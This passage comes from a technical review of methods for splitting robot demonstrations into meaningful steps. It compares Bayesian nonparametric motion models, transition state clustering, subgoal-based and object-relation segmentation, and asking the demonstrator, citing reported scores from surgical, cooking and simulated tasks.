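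Taniguchi and colleagues tested the model on 40 simulated sequences with five letters and four words, and on recordings of four Japanese speakers. Each speaker twice read 30 sentences made from a vocabulary of five words that contain only vowels. The scores are adjusted Rand indices, which measure how well two groupings agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

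| Data | Two stages, letters | Two stages, words | Joint model, letters | Joint model, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, least noise | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Simulated, most noise | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Speech, one speaker at a time | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

On real speech, the joint model was no better at identifying letters, but its word score was more than four times as high because it tolerated errors in the letters.

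The model did much worse with several speakers at once. When Taniguchi and colleagues combined all four speakers, using half as many recordings in total as in the main test, the letter score fell to 0.30 and the word score to 0.10. The model tended to give the same vowel a different letter for each speaker. Demonstrators with different styles could cause the same problem, since the model would not find a shared word for "pick up" if it gave each person's movements different letters.

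The joint model is also slow. The small speech test took about four hours for 100 iterations, and the time grows with the cube of the maximum word length. Taniguchi and colleagues say the older two-stage method worked well on driving data, which are smooth enough that letter errors are fairly rare. They also mention its use on human motion, but they did not test the joint model on either kind of data.

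### Whether steps are words

Words could solve two problems from the robot experiments. The twist in a grasp and the twist that drives a screw could be the same letter in two different words, so the model could distinguish their purposes without a second movement rule. With ten equally likely letters, spelling a new three-letter word adds a penalty of about 7 nats, far less than the 265 nats for another VAR rule on eight measurements. The model could then use the order of the letters to separate the twists after about ten examples.

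The model could also separate consecutive repeats. It divided the vowel sequence "ie ie" into two instances of one word, so it might divide several attempts to insert a peg in the same way, if it could tell apart the movements within each attempt.

However, evidence for where a word ends comes largely from variation in what follows it. If every demonstration goes reach, grasp, lift, carry, lower, release, the order gives almost no evidence about whether this is one six-letter word or two words, "pick up" and "put down". If the teacher picks up a cup and sometimes puts it down but sometimes pours from it, there is a reason to end a word after the lift. Intended steps are therefore most likely to appear at the upper level when the teacher combines them in different ways, and five repetitions of the same task would provide little evidence for them.

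### Separating movement from sensor noise

A VAR treats noise in the recording as part of the movement. Suppose a hand's true position has a variance of 1 and follows a first-order rule with a = 0.95, and a camera adds independent errors with a variance of 0.25. The best first-order rule for the recorded positions has a = 0.76. A more accurate camera would give a different rule for the same movement.

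A switching linear dynamical system avoids this by applying the rule to a hidden path x instead of the measurements:

xₜ = Aₖ xₜ₋₁ + eₜ
yₜ = C xₜ + wₜ,

where wₜ is the measurement noise. Sieb, Schultheis and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Trajectory Segmentation by Means of Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, use this model with a sticky HDP prior to segment robot trajectories. They wanted good starting cuts for ProbS, an algorithm that builds a library of movement primitives. Simpler rules, such as cutting wherever the velocity is zero, work only on a narrow range of problems.

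Their sampler draws the modes given the current hidden path, then redraws the path given the modes. The second step uses a Kalman smoother, which combines the rule's predictions with measurements from before and after each time step. Sieb and colleagues acknowledge that this approach needs a lot of computation and tuning. They tested it on a randomly generated trajectory with known switches, so the test does not show how well the method finds steps in a person's demonstration.

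They also set C to the identity matrix, which makes the hidden path a denoised copy of the recording. The hidden path still follows a first-order rule with no constant term, so the model has the same trouble with opposite reaches as a VAR. A hidden state that included velocity could represent smooth changes in speed better, but the model would have more parameters to learn.

### Modelling a segment as a curve

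Another option is to drop the step-by-step rule and treat the measurement as a smooth function of the time τ since the segment began:

y(τ) = f(τ) + noise, with f ~ GP(m, k)
k(τ, τ′) = σ² exp(−(τ − τ′)²/(2ℓ²)).

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over curves. The function m is the average curve, σ sets how far curves typically depart from it, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly they bend. With ℓ = 5 steps, departures from m have a correlation of 0.98 one step apart and 0.14 ten steps apart. The Gaussian process hidden semi-Markov models of Tomoaki Nakamura, Masatoshi Nagano and colleagues give each mode its own Gaussian process and infer the cuts at the same time.

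One curve can cover an entire reach that speeds up and slows down, so adding demonstrations favors splitting the reach less strongly than before. The curve also distinguishes between a reach from −1 to 1 and its reverse. If the model has learned the first reach with a noise of 0.1, the reverse starts at 1 instead of −1, which is 20 standard deviations away. Because the curve depends on the time since the segment began, it also distinguishes a new attempt at inserting a peg from a continuation of the last one.

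A curve in fixed coordinates includes the target's position, so reaches for cups in different places become different curves, whereas a VAR might group them. Slow and fast versions of the same motion fail to line up. The standard calculation for fitting the curves is also slow, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Dynamical Clustering of Time Series* (Pérez-Herrero, Félix and colleagues, 2025) adds a second Gaussian process that stretches or compresses time within each segment. Each cluster's curve can also drift from one example to the next under a linear rule. An HDP prior allows any number of clusters. The method can recognise repeated segments but needs their boundaries as input.

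Modeling drift could be useful if a teacher's movements gradually change during a long session. Two prior covariances, one for drift and one for noise, determine whether the model treats a change as drift or as random variation. The curve follows the change if the drift covariance is larger, and otherwise stays close to an average with the examples scattered around it.

The main numerical test used heartbeats that cardiologists had labeled in 48 half-hour recordings. Purity is the share of heartbeats whose label matches the most common label in their cluster.

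| Method | Clusters | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier heartbeat clustering method | 629 | 97.15% |
| New method, all beats together | 335 | 97.12% |
| New method, one beat at a time | 539 | 97.31% |

Purity alone is a poor measure, because it tends to rise with more clusters, and putting every heartbeat in one cluster would give about 68%. Matching the earlier method with just over half as many clusters is an improvement. About half of the remaining errors were abnormal beats in clusters of mostly normal ones. Rare steps in a demonstration could similarly be clustered with common ones. The version that processes one beat at a time could keep up with the recording only without the time adjustment.

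Pérez-Herrero and colleagues also grouped the paths of people walking through a Czech train station on one day. They turned off the drift because many people walk at the same time, so the paths have no natural order. The method put people who took similar routes in opposite directions into separate clusters. They did not compare these clusters with labels, but people walking to a platform usually have a different purpose from people walking away from it. Here, direction is enough to tell the two groups apart.

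## Using goals, objects and reference frames to find steps

A model of motion alone cannot separate two steps whose recorded motions are the same. Several methods therefore add other information, such as where movements change, which objects move, what forces act on the hand, or what point the demonstrator was trying to reach. Each addition assumes something about what a step is, and the results are worse when a task does not fit that assumption.

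### Clustering the points where movements change

Two surgeons may take different paths to a needle but close the gripper at nearly the same place. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, in *Transition State Clustering*, therefore group the points at which one movement gives way to another, instead of the movements themselves. Their algorithm (TSC) works as follows:

1. Pair each measurement with the next one, and fit a Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians to the pairs. Each cluster corresponds to one linear rule. Where consecutive pairs fall into different clusters, record the state of the robot as a transition state.
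2. Discard transitions into or out of rules that appear in too few demonstrations. In the experiments, the minimum was 80%.
3. If the same transition occurs twice in a row, align the two segments in time and merge them if they follow nearly the same path.
4. Fit another Dirichlet process mixture to the remaining transition states. Each cluster is an ellipsoidal region in space.
5. Cluster the times within each region, in case the hand passes through the same place at two stages of the task.

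A Gaussian over pairs of measurements has its own mean, which acts as the constant term that Niekum and colleagues' rule lacks, so the mixture can distinguish a reach from its reverse. But it also models the hand's position, so the same movement in two places may get two clusters. And because a mixture has no stickiness, noise can produce false transitions, which the later steps have to remove.

Pruning works against the beta process's main advantage, that a demonstration can have a mode of its own. In the whiteboard task, an 80% threshold would remove the accidental shoulder twitch, but also the overhead lift that the teacher meant to show. Merging repeats would discard the failed attempts to insert a peg, which Niekum and colleagues wanted the robot to learn from.

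The researchers tested TSC on three surgical training tasks. In ten demonstrations of cutting a circle out of gauze, TSC found seven clusters after pruning, compared with six transitions marked by hand. The extra cluster separated cutting the initial notch from continuing the cut, which the human labels did not. The other two tasks came from JIGSAWS, the recordings on which *COMPASS* measured agreement between annotators. In 28 demonstrations of needle passing, one cluster left after pruning was spurious, probably because two of the loops were close together and surgeons made many small adjustments there. In 39 demonstrations of suturing, pruning removed 11 of 23 clusters. The remaining clusters from early in the task matched the human labels well, but some of the later ones did not.

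Krishnan and colleagues report that TSC found 83% of the needle-passing transitions and 73% of the suturing transitions that experts had annotated. These percentages are the share of TSC's clusters that contained exactly one annotated transition, so they do not count annotated transitions that TSC missed. Before scoring, the researchers also dropped rare gestures from the expert labels and merged consecutive repeats. The gesture labels are also uncertain, since the annotators in *COMPASS* agreed poorly with the original labels on both tasks.

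The comparison with autoregressive HMMs used only synthetic data. On that data, TSC recovered the true segments 49% more accurately than the alternatives and ran 100 times faster than the autoregressive models. The journal version, *Transition state clustering* (Patil, Lea and colleagues, 2017), gives the 49% figure for the highest noise level. In a simpler simulation with repeated movements, an HMM with the correct number of states was more accurate than TSC, but it did much worse with one state too many. The surgical tests did not include a BP-AR-HMM, so they cannot show whether it or TSC comes closer to a surgeon's steps.

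TSC used information that the BP-AR-HMM lacks in Niekum and colleagues' experiments. TSC's researchers watched the videos and marked when the gripper held something and how deep the needle or tool had gone. In the circle task, the operator has to re-enter the notch to cut the other half, and people approached it from slightly different angles, so position alone located this transition unreliably. With the grasp signal added, the transition states clustered around the point where the gripper was ready to cut. TSC may therefore agree with the experts partly because a person had already marked the events that define some of the steps.

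The regions are also in fixed coordinates, which suits a training board that doesn't move. If a cup moved between demonstrations, the grasps would be scattered across the table and might not form a cluster. Niekum and colleagues deal with this after segmentation by looking for endpoints that cluster relative to an object. *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024) applies transition state clustering to robots that assist surgeons.

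### Recognising a movement in another orientation

A model that works in fixed coordinates may use two modes for rolling dough along a table and rolling it across, though a person would probably call both "rolling". In *Transform-Invariant Non-Parametric Clustering of Covariance Matrices*, Nadia Figueroa and Aude Billard add a second level to a beta process HMM with Gaussian emissions. The lower level finds modes as usual, and the upper level groups modes that differ only by rotation, position or scale.

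The comparison uses each mode's covariance matrix, which describes an ellipsoid around its measurements. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N give the squared lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. For modes i and j, the method computes the ratio of each pair of axes,

rₖ = √(λₖ⁽ⁱ⁾/λₖ⁽ʲ⁾),

and then the variance Δ of these ratios. (It divides in whichever direction gives the larger average ratio.) If one ellipsoid is a rotated and enlarged copy of the other, all the ratios are equal and Δ is zero. The similarity is 1/(1 + υΔ), where υ depends on the number of measurements and a tolerance setting.

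Suppose one mode has axes of length 6, 2 and 1, and another has axes of length 3, 1 and 0.5 in a different orientation. The ratios between matching axes are all 2, so the similarity is 1. If the first mode is instead compared with a sphere whose axes all have length 2, the ratios are 3, 1 and 0.5. Their variance is 1.17, and the similarity falls to 0.43 at the tolerance the researchers used. A variant of the Chinese restaurant process then groups the modes, with similar ones more likely to join the same group.

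The upper level keeps the modes' emission distributions separate, because a single Gaussian stretched over both directions of rolling would describe neither direction and could include unrelated movements between them.

Figueroa and Billard tested the model on people guiding robot arms through three cooking tasks. In the grating task, they created the difference in viewpoint themselves by recording half of the demonstrations relative to the robot's base and half relative to the grater. The table gives the Hamming error against human labels, averaged over ten runs.

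| Task | Sticky HDP-HMM | Beta process HMM | The same, then grouping | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grating a carrot, 3 actions | 30% | 34% | 12% | 13% |
| Rolling dough, 3 actions | 63% | 59% | 36% | 35% |
| Peeling a zucchini, 5 actions | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |

Grouping helped greatly where the same action occurred in different orientations, but it hardly helped with peeling, where orientation varied less. Fitting both levels together was barely better than grouping the modes afterwards.

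Some of the improvement arises because the Hamming error penalises extra modes. For dough rolling, grouping reduced the average number of modes from 9.5 to about three, which is the number of labelled actions. For grating, a score that tolerates differences in the level of detail was slightly worse after grouping (0.11 against 0.09, where lower is better). The cuts in that task were apparently about as good before grouping, and the gain came from recognising which segments belonged together, which still helps a robot that needs several examples of each skill.

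The paper describes its results as "human-level decomposition", which is hard to reconcile with errors of 35% and 39%, especially without a second annotator for comparison. The similarity measure also ignores differences that matter to a demonstrator. A covariance matrix does not record the order of the measurements, so a reach and its exact reverse have a similarity of 1. In the peeling task, the model failed to separate rotating the zucchini from reaching to peel it because the movements were so similar. The paper suggests measuring changes in the vegetable's colour or shape, which would add information about the object rather than the motion.

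### Grouping actions by the subgoal they serve

Willibald and Lee assume that every skill aims at a subgoal, which they define as a region of hand positions and orientations relative to important objects. Their algorithm assigns each time step to a skill based on whether the demonstrator's movement was an efficient way to reach that skill's subgoal and whether the sensor readings were typical of the skill.

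Every point that the hand visited is a candidate subgoal. Reaching a subgoal earns a reward of 1, which shrinks by a factor q for each step it takes. Dividing the reward for the demonstrated path by the reward for the best possible path gives a score of

ε = qⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where the demonstrator took n steps from the current point to the candidate and the shortest route takes m. Take q = 0.95 and the start of the whiteboard task. If the hand reaches the marker in 20 steps and no route is shorter, the marker scores 1. If it reaches the checkbox after 60 steps, although a direct route would have taken 25, the checkbox scores 0.95³⁵, or 0.17. The early movement therefore looks aimed at the marker. Points partway along a straight reach also score 1 at first, but each scores zero once the hand has passed it for good. Only the end of the reach explains all of it.

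The probability of a time step under skill k multiplies this score, turned into a probability, by a Gaussian for the sensor readings f:

p = [exp(bε(gₖ)) / Σ_g exp(bε(g))] × N(f | μₖ, Cₖ).

Here gₖ is the skill's subgoal in this demonstration, the sum runs over all the candidates, and b sets how strongly the model assumes that the demonstrator takes efficient routes. The readings can include forces, distances to objects and the state of the gripper. A Chinese restaurant process prior means the number of skills need not be fixed in advance, and another prior favours subgoals that lie close together across demonstrations. The sampler alternates between choosing subgoals and reassigning time steps.

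This method finds steps closer to the intended ones than a VAR does in at least one of the earlier cases. Reaching for the marker and drawing the X have endpoints defined relative to different objects, so they can become different skills during segmentation, without a later splitting stage. The method can also account for a hand moving away from a cup to get around an obstacle. The hand's direction alone would suggest that it was leaving the cup, but with a model of the obstacle, the detour is an efficient route to it.

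The main published comparison uses one simulated demonstration, in which a robot approaches a box, pushes it off a table, moves on to a turning point and comes back.

| Method | Information used | Correct time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals and sensor readings | Hand path, force and distances | 89% |
| Gaussian mixture | Force and distances | 80% |
| Changepoint detection | Changes in force | 77% |
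| Waypoint extraction | Hand path | 73% |
| Subgoals alone | Hand path | 42% |

The mixture missed the turning point because the forces before and after the push were similar, so it put both movements in one cluster. The version with subgoals alone, an earlier method with a less demanding score, assigned most of the demonstration to one skill aimed at the demonstration's final position. Combining the two sources of information clearly worked better on this task, but a single demonstration is little evidence of how people's movements vary, and the comparison did not include an HMM. Willibald and Lee also segmented one demonstration in which a person picked up an object and aligned it on top of another. The algorithm found six skills, several of which were near the objects and could be told apart only by the gripper.

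The method discards any skill that does not appear in every demonstration. This is stricter than TSC's 80% rule, and a step that only one person performs would be lost unless a later demonstration added it separately. The method also has no transition probabilities, so it cannot learn that a grasp usually follows a reach. Its subgoals are still hand positions, so a person who cleans a table in two passes would have the same subgoals as one who polishes and then buffs it.

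The subgoal score comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's actions to infer what reward they are pursuing. Related methods learn a separate reward function, rather than a movement rule, for each segment, and some need many more demonstrations.

### Contacts, objects, grippers and words

Force sensors can detect some boundaries that do not show up in position data. Hartwig and colleagues divide a demonstration into three types of motion: free movement through the air, "guarded" movement that ends on contact, and "compliant" movement that maintains contact, such as wiping. Their proposed neural network takes velocities, forces and torques as input, 12 numbers per time step, and learns from hand-labelled recordings of 11 tasks. The researchers were still collecting the data, so there are no accuracy figures yet.

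This scheme could separate hovering above a whiteboard from pressing on it. But it cannot discover a new kind of step, because every step must be one of the three types. For example, wiping a board and drawing an X on it are both compliant. In the box-pushing test, changepoint detection on the force signal found the start and end of the push but missed the turning point, where nothing touched the robot.

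Other methods define a step by what happens to the objects. Röfer and colleagues track every object and measure how well the movement of one predicts the movement of another over a short window:

MI = ½ ln(|Σᵢ| |Σⱼ| / |Σᵢⱼ|).

Σᵢ and Σⱼ are the covariances of the two objects' poses, Σᵢⱼ is their joint covariance, and the bars denote determinants. For two positions along a line, the mutual information is about 2 nats if their correlation is 0.99 and 0.005 nats if it is 0.1. A high value suggests that the hand is holding or pushing the object. Since a grasp begins before the object moves, the method learns how far apart the hand and object are while they move together, and uses this distance to find when the connection began.

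A new step begins whenever an object joins or leaves the group that moves with a hand. This separates picking up from putting down, which Niekum and colleagues' model put in the same mode. To combine demonstrations, the method matches objects by their appearance or names, then matches events in the way that makes object positions most consistent. If a cup always ends up in the same place relative to a tray, but not relative to a lamp, the tray is the relevant object. A few demonstrations can be enough, and nobody has to name the steps.

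The main weakness of this definition would show in the whiteboard task, where drawing the X would produce no event because the marker stays in the gripper and the board does not move. The method also needs several thresholds and a clear view of the objects, and it always produces a single fixed order of steps, even if the demonstrators used different orders.

Cutting wherever the gripper opens or closes is simpler still. Röfer and colleagues mention recent imitation-learning methods that cut at these points or where the hand slows down, and then describe each piece relative to an object. Cutting at gripper events needs no training data and marks most grasps and releases precisely, but it misses pushing, wiping and every boundary that falls while the robot is holding something.

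Language labels come closest to the demonstrator's own description, because a label such as "grasp the marker" names a purpose. But *Cortex* needs the list of step names in advance, and the labels in *PDRVLA* come from a model's interpretation of the images rather than from the demonstrator. Because that model processes about one frame per second, it can also miss a grasp that takes half a second. ORION, a method that learns from a single video, instead uses a language annotation to select the relevant objects and then cuts the video by velocity.

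| Method | Input besides hand motion | Human labels or names | Steps it can discover | Uncertainty about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP-AR-HMM | None required | None | Any with a distinct movement rule | Yes, if the samples are kept |
| Contact types | Forces and torques | Labelled recordings | None beyond three fixed types | Not in the proposed output |
| Object relations | Positions of all objects | None for the steps | Those that change which objects move together | No, only about object positions |
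| Gripper events | Gripper opening | None | Those that begin or end with a grasp or release | No |
| Language labels | Usually images | Step names, from a person or a model | Those that someone or some model can name | Usually not |

A robot could combine several of these with a Bayesian model by adding forces, gripper state or distances to objects to the measurements. The posterior would then also cover the new boundaries. However, each added measurement gives every VAR mode more parameters, so a short step might become harder to find even though the recording contains more information about it.

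### Asking the demonstrator

Boyea and Majewicz Fey (2024), in *Segmentation of Surgical Motion Using Instantaneous Screw Axes*, note that algorithms that do not use human labels can find mathematical structure that does not match an observer's judgement. The most direct way to check for this is to ask the person who gave the demonstration.

Asking the demonstrator can settle cases that recordings cannot, such as whether two identical passes over a table were one step or two. If both are equally likely beforehand and the demonstrator answers correctly 95% of the time, one answer raises the odds to 19 to 1 in favor of what the demonstrator said.

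Some robots already take this kind of input for other purposes. In the table assembly, the teacher pressed a button to change arms, which also forced a cut. Willibald and Lee's robot asks the user to confirm that a disturbance is new when most of the readings are unlike any it has recorded before. A robot could similarly replay two segments and ask whether they were the same action.

The robot could use the posterior samples to choose its questions. Asking about a cut that appears in half of them yields one bit of information, compared with 0.29 bits for a cut that appears in 95%. But this strategy would miss the most serious mismatches. The model may assign a probability near one to several attempts to insert a peg being a single segment, and the robot would then never ask about them. The robot should therefore also ask open questions, such as how many steps the task had, or let the person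 mark boundaries on a replay of one demonstration.

Attaching the answers to segments is probably better than forcing them into the movement model. Two identical wrist twists can then have different step labels but still share a mode, which lets the model learn the motion from all the examples. With a few labelled examples, one can also train a classifier on small differences in movement, as Cavallo and colleagues did for pouring and drinking.

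A demonstrator may describe a task more coarsely when asked "What did you do?" than when asked "What would you teach separately?" If someone calls "pick up the marker" one step, the robot may still need separate controllers for the reach and the grasp, so it would have to keep its own finer segments within that step.
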